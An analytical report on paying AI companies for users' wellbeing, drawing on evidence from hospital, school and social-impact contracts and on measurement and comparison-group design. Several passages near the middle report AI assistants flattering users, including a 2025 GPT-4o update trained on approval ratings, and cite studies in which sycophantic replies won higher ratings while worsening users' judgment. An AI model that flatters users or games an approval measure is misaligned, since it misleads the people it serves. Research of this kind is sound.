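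Cochrane's *Pay for performance*, a 2019 review of 27 studies of six hospital schemes, concluded that the effects on patients were small at best, but it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, so it doesn't prove that the payments fail. Newer reviews of family medicine are only a little more positive. *General practice incentives* (Harris, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 earlier reviews and found small improvements, mainly in the activities that earned money, and too little evidence to judge the effect on deaths. *From Volume to Value* (August 2026) also found more consistent gains in care than in patients' health.

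Harris and colleagues noticed that the more rigorous reviews were less likely to report benefits. One likely reason is that many studies don't allow for improvement that was already under way, a problem that *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes.

### The same money without the conditions

A scheme that pays bonuses also gives clinics more money to spend, so care may improve because the clinic wanted the bonus or because it could finally afford drugs and nurses. *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021), a Cochrane review of 59 studies from low- and middle-income countries, looks at this question.

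Most of the studies compared outcome payments with carrying on as before, and in these the payments seemed to improve most health outcomes slightly. Seventeen studies used a stricter comparison, usually with clinics that received unconditional extra funding, and in these the payments had little or no effect on health. So much of the benefit in poorer countries may have come from the extra money rather than from tying it to outcomes.

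This matters for the Meaning Alignment Institute's plan too. If an outcome contract pays an AI company $24 a month per user instead of $20, and its users do better, the reason might be that the extra $4 paid for a better model or more human support. A fair test would pay another company the same $24 with no conditions.

### Schools

Accountability schemes reward or sanction schools according to their pupils' test results. The largest was No Child Left Behind, a US federal law signed in January 2002. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade, roughly ages 8 to 14, and raise their targets to reach 100% proficiency in 2014. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing the targets had to offer transfers and tutoring, and eventually reorganise.

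No Child Left Behind changed much less in states that already had similar schemes. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) used these states as the comparison in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved, particularly among low-achieving pupils, but fourth-grade reading scores did not.

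Dee and Jacob took their scores from a national sample test that had no consequences for schools. Because that test worked as an audit measure, the gain in mathematics is much more convincing than a rise in the states' own test results would have been.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (David Deming and colleagues, 2016) tracked pupils who entered Texas high schools in the second half of the 1990s. Where a school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher, were more likely to complete a four-year degree and earned about 1% more at age 25. Where schools were trying to earn a better rating on the same tests, there was no overall benefit, and low-scoring pupils, who had gained in the first case, ended up with less education and lower earnings.

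Three well-known randomised trials paid teachers directly, which neither of these schemes did. Matthew Springer and colleagues (2010) ran one in Nashville, Roland Fryer (2013) evaluated one in New York, and Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) ran one in Andhra Pradesh, India.

| Trial | Bonus | Length | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville, 296 middle-school mathematics teachers | Up to $15,000 a year for each teacher | 3 years | None overall |
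| New York, more than 200 schools | $3,000 per teacher if the school met its target | 3 years | None, or slightly negative |
| Andhra Pradesh, 300 rural primary schools | About 3% of annual pay on average | 2 years | +0.27 standard deviations in mathematics, +0.17 in language |

Nashville's fifth-graders improved in the second and third years, but the gain didn't last into the next grade. About half the teachers had left the trial by the end, which makes its result less certain.

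In Andhra Pradesh, pupils also improved in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Other randomly chosen schools received extra teaching staff or materials worth about as much as the bonuses, and their pupils improved less. Diaconu and colleagues found the opposite for health, but this comparison is the best evidence in either field that attaching conditions to money can improve results more than the money alone.

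*Teacher Merit Pay* (Lam Pham and colleagues, 2021) combined 37 studies of bonuses for teachers. In the 26 US studies, the average gain was 0.043 standard deviations. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to just below the 52nd.

### Were the bonuses too small?

Defenders of outcome payments often reply that most schemes put too little money at stake. They have a point about American hospitals. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that Hospital Value-Based Purchasing changed most hospitals' payments by less than 0.5 percent a year. Justin Dimick, senior author on the four-year evaluation, said in the University of Michigan's *Hospital value-based purchasing program falls short of goals* that the incentives were probably too small, and the measures too complex for clinicians to act on. Arnold Epstein, who co-wrote the Premier study, also blamed small incentives. The English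 hospitals, which had larger bonuses, did better for a while.

Still, the size of the payments doesn't easily explain which schemes worked. The QOF put up to a quarter of practices' income at stake and had no clear effect on deaths. Nashville offered bonuses of $15,000 and saw no overall effect, while bonuses of 3% worked in Andhra Pradesh. These schemes differ in so many ways that comparing them proves little, but comparisons within a single scheme also suggest that payment size doesn't explain the results.

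*Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* compares hospitals that treated many Medicare patients, and so had more money at stake, with hospitals that treated few. Death rates did not differ meaningfully between them. In the Premier scheme, hospitals eligible for larger bonuses followed recommended care more closely, but Jha and colleagues, quoted in PNHP's *Another P4P dud*, found no sign that this saved more patients. *Is the evidence on the effectiveness of pay for performance schemes* (Zaresani and Scott, 2021) analyses 116 studies and finds only weak evidence that larger payments produced significant results more often.

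These results are compatible with a minimum size below which a bonus has little effect. A hospital's managers may not notice a bonus of 0.5%, so raising it to 5% could help. Above that minimum, the size of the bonus seems to matter less than whether staff can affect the measure. A family practice can call in every patient with diabetes for an eye test, and performance on complex tasks of this kind improved by 24 points in the QOF's first year. Controlling blood pressure also requires the patient to take the tablets, and it improved by less than 3 points. A death at 70 may depend on decades of smoking that no practice could have prevented.

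Starting quality also matters. Across the QOF's indicators, the correlation between how good care already was and how much it improved in the first year was −0.77, so practices gained most where they had been doing worst. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association made a similar argument about hospitals in AHA (2017). She was not surprised that payment added little, because Medicare had published many of the measures for years before it paid for them. The schools in Andhra Pradesh had plenty of room to improve. Teachers there reported giving more homework, practice tests and extra classes in response to the bonus, though they did not turn up more often.

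### What to expect from an AI company

When a payer signs a contract with an AI company, the rewarded measure will probably rise in the first year, but that wouldn't prove that users are better off. A sensible starting guess is that their wellbeing will improve slightly. If users rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, answers typically have a standard deviation of around 2. If the contract does as well as the average American teacher bonus, 0.043 standard deviations, the average user would gain less than a tenth of a point.

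An effect this small could still be worth paying for across millions of users, because an assistant costs little to run for each of them. But a randomised trial would need roughly 8,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the Institute's planned pilot had 200 people.

An AI company may respond more strongly than a hospital, partly because a much larger share of its payment could be at risk. The share is about half in ACCESS, compared with 2% for American hospitals. An AI company can also change how its assistant talks to every user with one update, while a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of staff to earn its bonus. But the company could roll out a way of gaming the measure just as quickly.

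The QOF's record suggests that an AI company would do better at improving outcomes close to the conversation, such as whether a user with worrying symptoms books an appointment, than at raising satisfaction with life as a whole, because it controls little in a user's life beyond the conversation. Results would also depend on how good the assistant is at the start, which is uncertain. If it flatters people and keeps them talking late into the night, it has a lot of room to improve, and the first contract might produce large, easy gains that later ones couldn't repeat.

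Before signing, the payer should work out what the same money would buy without the outcome clause. If the payer already knows what is wrong, for example that the assistant flatters its users, it can require the company to fix the problem under an ordinary contract and then test whether the fix worked. Paying for outcomes makes more sense when the payer doesn't know what should change and the company can find out.

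## Choosing what to count as wellbeing

Nobody has settled what wellbeing is, but The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that people broadly agree on much of what makes a life go well, such as close relationships and meaningful work. This agreement is enough to guide research, but a contract has to specify what question to ask, what scale to use for the answers, and when to ask it.

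The rewarded measure should be reliable, change when people's lives improve, and be cheap to collect from thousands of users. None of the main candidates does well on all three. A measure is reliable if people whose lives haven't changed give roughly the same answer twice. Researchers often express this as a correlation between two rounds of answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the first round doesn't help predict the second.

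| Measure | What it asks | Reliability | Sensitivity to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied people are with their lives, often from 0 to 10 | About 0.6 over two weeks | Low, except after major events such as losing a job | Seconds |
| Symptom scale (PHQ-9) | How often nine symptoms of depression occurred in the past two weeks | 0.84 over two days | High for people with symptoms, almost none for people without | A few minutes |
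| Loneliness scale (UCLA) | How often people lack companionship or feel left out | 0.73 over a year for the 20-question version | Moderate, and coarse in the short versions | One to five minutes |
| Momentary mood | How people feel now, or felt during each part of yesterday | About 0.6 for one day's mood, higher when averaged over many days | High, including to trivial events | Seconds each time, but many interruptions |
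| Satisfaction rating | Whether people liked a reply or a service | Varies with the question and the moment | High, but to the product more than to the user's life | Almost nothing |
| Personal goals | How far people have moved towards goals they set | Depends on who words and scores the goals | High | A conversation at the start and another at the end |
| AI interview | Open questions about what has changed and why | Little studied across repeated interviews | Unknown | Little computing, but perhaps 20 minutes of the user's time |

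The figure for the PHQ-9 comes from Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), who compared answers given in a clinic with answers given by phone within 48 hours. Krueger and Schkade (2008) questioned 229 women twice, two weeks apart, about their lives and moods, and Russell (1996) retested the UCLA loneliness scale after a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the gaps between tests differ, and over a year some people really do become lonelier.

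The PHQ-9 looks like the best instrument in the table, but it suits only some of an assistant's users. Someone who starts with a score of 3 can't lower it by 5 points, however much better their life gets. Life satisfaction applies to every user, but it hardly changes. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, describe the related problem that wellbeing changes slowly while companies adjust their AI systems quickly. A company that gets one life-satisfaction score a year will probably base its adjustments in the meantime on a measure that changes faster, such as daily use.

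Loneliness scales have a longer record in judging programmes. The UK government's *Research on the measurement of loneliness* identified 50 studies that judged a programme by changes in people's loneliness, and the UCLA scale and a three-question version of it were among the most commonly used. But an AI companion makes the answers harder to interpret. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening might honestly report that he no longer lacks companionship, even though he sees fewer people than before. The payer has to decide in advance whether to count that as a success.

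Letting users set their own goals would reduce the risk of paternalism. A common method, goal attainment scaling, scores the result for each goal from −2 (much less than expected) to +2 (much more than expected). But someone has to decide what to expect, and an assistant that helps its user word the goal can suggest an easy one, which the user may gladly accept.

### Interviews conducted by AI

The Meaning Alignment Institute's plan includes interviews, and the Institute suggests that the easiest method is for each person to keep a profile of which sources of meaning are fulfilled, which aren't, and what has helped. Interviews can reveal benefits that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. In the Institute's car-repair example, a customer might value what the mechanic taught her as well as the working car. Van der Maden and colleagues note that designers lack methods for connecting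 small, qualitative studies of wellbeing to large-scale numbers. AI interviews could fill that gap.

There is decent evidence that a computer can score wellbeing from ordinary language. Kjell and colleagues (2022) had a language model read what 608 people wrote about their lives, and its estimates correlated at 0.85 with their scores on a standard scale, which is about as high as the correlation when people take such a scale twice. Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model given a person's transcript could then predict their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the person could reproduce them two weeks later.

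Both studies show that people's words contain much of the information that a questionnaire captures at a single moment. But a contract pays for change, and a method that distinguishes happy people from unhappy people well may still be poor at detecting that one person has become slightly happier. To find out, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly, including some whose lives had clearly improved according to other evidence. Until someone does this, I would not base the payment on an AI interview. The interview would be more useful as an audit measure alongside a fixed questionnaire, and it could also help show why a score had changed.

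### What happened when payers relied on self-reports

Ways to Wellness, in Newcastle, was one of the first contracts to pay for a wellbeing score. It was a social impact bond, a form of outcome-based contract in which investors fund the service and are repaid from the outcome payments. From 2015 to 2021, its link workers supported people aged 40 to 74 with long-term illnesses, helping them exercise, see other people and sort out practical problems. The intended split was 30% of payment for wellbeing and 70% for lower hospital costs (Drinkwater, 2017).

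The wellbeing part used the Wellbeing Star. A patient and a link worker use it together to score several areas of the patient's life, at the start and every six months. *Ways to Wellness Social Impact Bond* (Ronicle and Stanworth, 2025) reports that some staff doubted whether the first score was a true baseline and whether every part of the Star was very relevant to a long-term illness. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Ways to Wellness* reports that one person involved had questioned from the beginning whether patients' own assessments were robust enough to base payments on.

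The results give some support to the doubters. In the first five years, 86% of 2,888 patients reported improvement in at least one of the Star's eight areas. But if each area had a one-in-five chance of rising at random, independently of the others, 83% of patients would improve in at least one. Link workers could also see that the pandemic was hurting their patients, yet the wellbeing results stayed much the same, which surprised the people running the project. Either the service protected its patients remarkably well or the Star failed to detect a very large shock.

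The project kept its credibility because of the hospital measure. Ronicle and Stanworth report that patients' hospital costs were 27% lower than those of a comparison group, and a representative of the local health payer suspected that the programme would have been scrapped without hard measures. Those measures also had problems, including a calculation error that distorted the results until late 2018, but the evaluators would still choose the same pair of measures.

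Reconnections, a social impact bond for lonely people over 50 in Worcestershire, had no second measure. It paid only for reductions on a four-question UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 4 to 12, measured after six and 18 months. Wooldridge and Fox (2024) found in *Reconnections* that many of the organisations providing the service distrusted the score because it could reflect a good or bad day. The contract partly dealt with this by paying for average changes. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Reconnecting social impact bonds to win win win in practice* explains that averaging smoothed out the fluctuations.

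Averaging scores works well against random good and bad days but does nothing about errors that push everyone's score the same way. For example, people had to score at least 8 to join Reconnections, and people chosen for a high score tend to score lower next time even without help. Wooldridge and Fox conclude that paying on a subjective measure alone is risky. But evaluators of the Fair Chance Fund, which paid for more objective outcomes such as employment, thought a wellbeing measure would have captured benefits the contract missed.

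An AI contract has no obvious equivalent of hospital costs. If an employer is paying, sick days might work as the measure. If users are paying through an intermediary, the intermediary could ask them how many evenings they spent with friends last week. This is still a self-report, but people can remember it more accurately than a feeling, and a cheerful chatbot can't change the count just by changing how users describe their week.

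### The same patients under two definitions of success

Providers in England's NHS talking therapies service, which treats depression and anxiety, were supposed to be paid for self-reported outcomes. NHS England's *Paying for quality and outcomes* (2018) describes a requirement for every local payer and provider to adopt this form of payment from April 2018. The service already collected scores on the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 anxiety scale, so the difficult question was what to count as success.

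*Incentives in Healthcare Systems* shows how much the choice of definition matters. It applies different definitions of a good outcome to records of about 7,000 patients whom one service treated between 2009 and 2012, before any outcome payments. To count as "recovery", a patient had to finish below the service's thresholds for both depression and anxiety. To count as "reliable change", a patient had to improve by at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale and 5 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, changes larger than measurement error would usually produce.

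| Depression at the start (PHQ-9) | Success under "recovery" | Success under "reliable change" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mild (5–9) | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe (20–27) | 22.9% | 40.6% |

With the same therapy, a clinic would do best with mildly depressed patients if it were paid for recovery, and with severely depressed patients if it were paid for reliable change. A service can drift towards the patients who bring in money without anyone planning it, through small changes to whom it accepts and how long it treats them. Medicare's ACCESS model pays mainly for change, so on this evidence participating companies may find it easier to succeed with more severe cases.

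The NHS tried to combine the definitions. It would pay for a patient's clinical outcome only if the improvement was reliable, and pay in full only if the patient also finished below the threshold. NHS England now publishes a similar combined figure, "reliable recovery", which was 48.1% in May 2026. This figure is always the lowest of the published measures because it is the strictest, so a payer that switched definitions halfway through a contract could make results look much worse or much better even if patients' outcomes hadn't changed.

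It is unclear how widely the NHS ever paid on these scores. NHS Greater Manchester's *FOI 2025/1423* (2025), a reply to an information request, explains that the national requirement was relaxed and that its local areas used the outcomes only for reporting. The national scheme gave a weight of 10% to reduced disability and improved wellbeing, and 15% to patients' satisfaction and choice of therapy. Greater Manchester cut wellbeing and disability to zero and raised satisfaction and choice to 25%. The reply gives no reason for the change, but satisfaction is easier to collect.

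### Medicare's mental-health score for insurers

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare coverage, and plans with high star ratings earn bonuses. The ratings include the share of a plan's surveyed members whose mental health is the same as or better than expected after two years. CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Measures* brought this measure back with a changed specification and a weight of 1, and CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures* raises its weight to 3. Bold's *Stars changes put mental health at the center of MA quality strategy* reports that plans averaged 3.2 out of 5 stars on the measure in 2026.

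The score comes from the VR-12, a short health survey that asks about physical health, energy, mood, social life and the effect of emotional problems on daily activities (*Quality of life of the Canadian population using the VR-12*). *The Burden of Colorectal Cancer Treatment on Quality of Life* gives the average American score as 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and treats a change of 2 points as clinically meaningful. *Depression and/or Anxiety and Health-Related Quality of Life Among Adults with Anemia* reports a reliability of 0.60 for the mental score and 0.78 for the physical score.

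These figures show how noisy one person's result is. The typical error in a single score is

standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.4 ≈ 6.3 points

A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is 6.3 × √2, or about 8.9 points. That is more than four times the change that matters, though it somewhat overstates the error because some people's mental health really did change between the tests. Across 500 people, the error in the average change falls to 8.9 ÷ √500, or 0.4 points. A payer can therefore use a questionnaire like this to pay for results across a large group, but payments based on each user's change would be close to random.

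The insurer SCAN has also challenged this item in court, along with nine other measures behind its 2026 rating. Its *Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that CMS published the specifications in annual technical notes without the formal rulemaking that the law requires. Whatever the court decides, a payer should expect those who lose out to examine how the measure was chosen and changed.

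### Satisfied patients and pleased users

People can be satisfied with something that leaves them worse off, but satisfaction still tempts payers because it costs almost nothing to measure and responds within days. Fenton and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed nearly 52,000 American adults and found that the patients most satisfied with their doctors spent more on drugs, were admitted to hospital more often and were 26% more likely to die than the least satisfied. The study adjusted for health but was not an experiment, so the link may exist because very ill people have more reason to appreciate a good doctor.

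Hospital Value-Based Purchasing has tied part of American hospitals' pay to patient surveys since it began. The survey at first made up 30% of a hospital's score. Most of its questions asked what happened, such as how often nurses listened carefully, which is better than asking whether patients were pleased. But it also asked how often staff controlled patients' pain and did everything they could to help with it. During the opioid epidemic, many doctors complained that these questions pushed them to prescribe opioids. CMS removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018. It said it knew of no empirical evidence of harm but wanted to remove any perceived pressure to prescribe.

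Research on whether opioid use is linked to higher patient ratings is mixed. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared 47 hospitals in Michigan and found no link between how much opioid medicine surgical patients received and how well the hospital scored on pain. But Sites and colleagues (2018) found that among people with joint, back and muscle conditions, those who used the most opioids were more likely to be highly satisfied with their care, although they were in worse health. Neither study tested whether the payments changed what doctors prescribed. I think the survey probably did less damage than its critics feared, partly because so little money depended on each question, a protection that an AI contract with half the fee at risk would not have.

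Optimising an AI model for users' approval can make it flatter them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

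Experiments have since shown the same conflict between what people like and what serves them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports on about 1,600 people who read or held conversations about personal conflicts, some from their own lives. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers as better and were more eager to use the model again. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots that agreed with people about politics made them more extreme and more certain in their views, and that people enjoyed these chatbots more than ones that disagreed.

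In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with this potential than to others. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's judgment and regretted it, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

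That last result is the most worrying for a contract. People who regret a decision can correct their rating later, so a payer could wait a month before asking, but waiting doesn't help with a user who still believes something false. Ratings are still a good way to detect an assistant that is rude, slow or useless, so a payer could reasonably set a minimum level of satisfaction, but it shouldn't pay more for each extra point above that level.

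### Paying for how the assistant behaves

A payer could test the assistant instead of relying on users' reports. A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores its replies, often using another AI model as the judge. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025), for example, scores models' answers on subjects such as relationships, meaning and finances. Benchmarks are quick, cheap and repeatable, but they measure the assistant's conduct rather than users' wellbeing, because no users take part.

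An AI model that scores well on a test may not help real people. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. The AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they worked alone from the full scenarios. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources of information. They left important details out of their questions or missed the right answer when the model gave it. A payer that relied on the scores the models got alone would have paid for a benefit that users didn't receive.

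Still, it is sometimes better to pay for an assistant's conduct than for outcomes, and suicide prevention is the clearest case. At roughly the American rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a payer whose contract covers 100,000 users would expect 14 deaths a year. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 7 to 21, so the payer couldn't tell an assistant that prevented a fifth of the deaths from one that prevented none. But the payer can check directly whether the assistant recognises a crisis and puts the user in touch with a person. It can do this before anyone is hurt, and without tying a company's income to the number of deaths.

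Measuring conduct also makes sense when good evidence already connects it to the outcome, when the outcome takes years to appear, or when there are too few users for a reliable average. Medicare is adding a measure of this kind to its ratings for insurers. According to Bold, from 2027 CMS will track whether members screened for depression get follow-up care within 30 days. A payer can easily check whether the appointment took place.

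## Working out what the provider caused

Even with an accurate measure, a payer can pay a company for improvement it didn't cause. If a woman scores 16 on the PHQ-9 in January and 10 in June, she has improved by 6 points. But the company's contribution is the difference between 10 and what she would have scored in June without its assistant. Nobody can observe that score, so the payer has to estimate it, usually from a comparison group of similar people who did not have the assistant.

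### How much people improve without help

People tend to look for help when they feel worst. A score from that moment reflects their usual state, a bad patch and some measurement error, and the last two usually fade. This is regression to the mean, and a simple formula gives its expected size:

expected next score = average + r × (first score − average)

Suppose the people a company might enrol average 6 on the PHQ-9, and the correlation r between their first and second scores, taken a few months apart, is 0.6. Without any treatment, someone who starts at 16 should then score about 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 the second time. That is a drop of 4 points, and Medicare's ACCESS model requires 5.

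Something similar probably happened when the NHS began paying for new multiple sclerosis drugs in 2002. Patients qualified only if they had suffered at least two relapses in the previous two years. In *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study*, Pickin, Cooper and colleagues (2009) found that relapses fell 54%, from 1.43 per year before treatment to 0.66 in the first year of treatment. They warned that some patients may have joined during an unusually bad spell. In earlier trials, the drugs themselves had reduced relapses by about 30%.

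Many people with depression also recover without treatment. *Remission in Depression and Associated Factors at Different Assessment Times* cites a meta-analysis of patients whose doctors had not diagnosed their depression. About a quarter recovered within three months, a third within six and half within a year. For young people with depression or anxiety, *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* puts the one-year figure at 54%. But it also cites findings that mild depression often persists in older adults, and most Medicare patients are over 65.

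None of these studies used the ACCESS targets, so the share of patients who would meet them anyway is unknown. ACCESS pays the full fee once half of a company's patients succeed. If 40% would succeed anyway, a company with no effect would earn 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the full fee, which is $11,520 for 100 first-year patients. A company that raised the success rate to 50% would earn the full $14,400, or $1,440 for each of the 10 successes it caused.

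Events in the wider world also affect wellbeing scores. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and MIT had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, they became slightly less lonely. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain the improvement. Under a contract that paid for the change in scores from before to after, OpenAI would have earned money for this improvement even if ChatGPT hadn't caused it.

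### Utah's preschool loan

A contract in Utah shows what can happen when the payer assumes a baseline. In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker began funding preschool places for children from poor families, eventually lending $7 million. They would get their money back with interest if the children later avoided special education, which costs the state extra.

*Investing in Our Future*, by Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, who helped to design or run the project, explains how it calculated the payments. Each child took a vocabulary test on entering preschool. Those who scored at least two standard deviations below the national average, as about 3% of children do, counted as high-risk. The designers assumed that, without preschool, 95% of this group would be at risk of school failure and referral for special education. For every year up to sixth grade that a high-risk child stayed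 out of special education, the investors would receive 95% of what the state would have spent, which was $2,607 for the first group.

Bellwether's *‘Stone Soup,’ Pre-K Edition* (2015) reports the first results. Of 595 children, 110 were high-risk, and only one of them went into special education in kindergarten. The investors received nearly $270,000, which matches the formula (109 × $2,607 × 0.95 = $269,955).

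The 99% success rate should have raised suspicion. Nine early-education experts reviewed the programme for the New York Times and questioned the result, according to K-12 Dive. The Centre for Public Impact reports that the newspaper suggested even a well-funded preschool can cut special-education placements by half at most. If so, one placement with preschool implies about two without it, and the programme would have prevented one placement, worth $2,477 under the formula. One child is far too little data for a serious estimate, but the gap between $2,477 and $270,000 shows how much of the payment depended on the 95%.

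Later results don't settle the matter. Through second grade, high-risk children needed special education less often than low-income children across Utah, but from third to sixth grade the rates were similar. The high-risk children had started with much lower scores than most, so catching up with the average could be a real achievement. It could also mean that a low vocabulary score at age three or four was a poor predictor of special education. Dubno and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of children with similarly low scores on another language test later needed special education. That is much higher than Utah's rate, which supports the programme, but well below 95%.

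The project did some things well. Only the independent evaluator knew which children were high-risk, so a school could not protect the payments by refusing to refer those children to special education. Utah also capped the investors' returns, at 7.26% for the second group. The state later funded preschool itself, and was spending $12 million a year by 2023. The Center for Global Development defended the loose measure by arguing that rigorous studies had already shown that good preschools reduce the need for special education. That is a good reason to pay for preschool, but a payer that already knows a service works could fund it directly and avoid paying investors a return.

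Dubno and colleagues explain that Utah couldn't build an accurate comparison group from its records because it had no way to identify children who had never attended preschool. But the project was meant to serve children on a waiting list, so if there were too few places for all of them, a lottery would have created a comparison group. Even without a lottery, the designers could have applied their formula to children from earlier years who had scored as badly as those in the project.

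### Britain's multiple sclerosis drugs

The British scheme did have a comparison group, but that group's records were unsuitable. In 2002 the NHS's cost-effectiveness body, NICE, declined to recommend four drugs for multiple sclerosis because they cost too much for their proven benefit. The Department of Health and the manufacturers then agreed to follow more than 5,000 patients for ten years and compare their disability with that of untreated patients. If the drugs did worse than promised, their prices would fall until the NHS paid no more than £36,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, the equivalent of a year in full health.

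The untreated patients came from old records in London, Ontario. In the first analysis, Boggild, Palace and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme*, found that patients on the drugs had deteriorated faster than the contract predicted, and even faster than the untreated Canadians. The shortfall was 113% on the scheme's own measure, 156% when the analysts filled in missing scores, and −72% when they used patients' raw starting scores, a result far better than predicted.

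Palace, Bregenzer and colleagues (2014) explain in *UK Multiple Sclerosis Risk-sharing Scheme* that the comparison had gone wrong because someone had smoothed the Ontario scores after the fact, which removed every improvement. Real patients have good years as well as bad ones, so the British scores weren't comparable. The Ontario data also included only 342 patients who met the British prescribing rules, and the analysts couldn't see individual records.

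The scheme's advisers postponed any price cut, which angered critics. Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5* complained that the NHS was still paying close to full price, about £50 million a year, and that the MS Trust, a charity that had campaigned for the drugs, ran the scheme day to day. Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme ‘a costly failure’* reported researchers' estimate that a prompt review after two years could have saved the NHS around £250 million.

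The scheme then switched its comparison group to 978 untreated patients from British Columbia, and its independent advisers approved a new analysis plan before anyone saw the next results. *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (Palace, Duddy and colleagues, 2018) reported that over ten years the drugs had reduced the worsening of disability by 28% in one statistical model and 7% in another. For the decline in quality of life, which mattered more for the price, the two models gave similar reductions of 23% and 24%.

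So the critics were probably wrong about the drugs, and a price cut in 2009 would have relied on bad data. But they were right to criticize the contract, because it left the NHS with all the cost of the uncertainty. An AI contract should specify the comparison group and the analysis before payments begin, and say who keeps the disputed money if the result is inconclusive.

### Four kinds of comparison group

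Organizations that pay digital health companies often have no comparison group of their own. PHTI (2026) interviewed more than 50 employers, insurers, digital health companies and other experts for its playbook on performance-based contracts. A benefits manager at the railway company Amtrak complained that most of the analyses he receives come from the sellers, "using assumptions that make them look good."

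Matching is the cheapest remedy. The payer finds non-users with the same age, sex, starting score and so on, and compares how the two groups change. But people who choose an assistant differ from those who don't in ways that no database records. The multiple sclerosis researchers had this problem in British Columbia. Once the drugs became available there, patients who were doing well were less likely to start treatment, so the untreated group had milder disease even though it met the same criteria. To avoid this, the researchers used only records from before 1996. A payer could not do the same for AI, because people's lives have changed in too many other ways since 2022.

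A staggered rollout gives everyone the assistant, but at different times. An employer with 20 offices could choose the order at random and compare the early offices with those still waiting. Facebook unintentionally created a similar comparison when it opened to American colleges in groups, starting in 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, relative to students at colleges without it. Once the last office joins, there is no group left to compare against, so this design suits the first year of a contract better than the fifth.

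With a randomised invitation, the payer encourages a random half of the population to use the assistant, perhaps with a free subscription, but anyone may still use it. Suppose the invitation raises use by 30 percentage points and average life satisfaction by 0.03 points. The effect on the people it persuaded is 0.03 ÷ 0.3, or 0.1 points. The difference between the groups is much smaller than this effect, so it is much harder to detect.

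A permanent holdout keeps a few per cent of eligible people, chosen at random, off the assistant or on an ordinary version of it for as long as the contract runs. It is the only one of the four designs that can measure what the company is adding in every year of the contract.

### How many people are enough

For two equal groups, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their scores and δ is the effect that the payer wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect of size δ. For life satisfaction, with its standard deviation of about 2, detecting a gain of 0.1 points takes 2 × 7.84 × 4 ÷ 0.01, or about 6,300 people per group. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations takes only about 175.

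The trial can be smaller if everyone also answers the same question before it starts. If the two answers correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first cuts the 6,300 to about 4,000. A holdout can also be much smaller than the group it is compared with. If a contract covers 100,000 people, a holdout of about 3,200 has the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 as two groups of 6,300. The randomised invitation needs far more people, about 70,000 per group if it raises use by only 30 percentage points.

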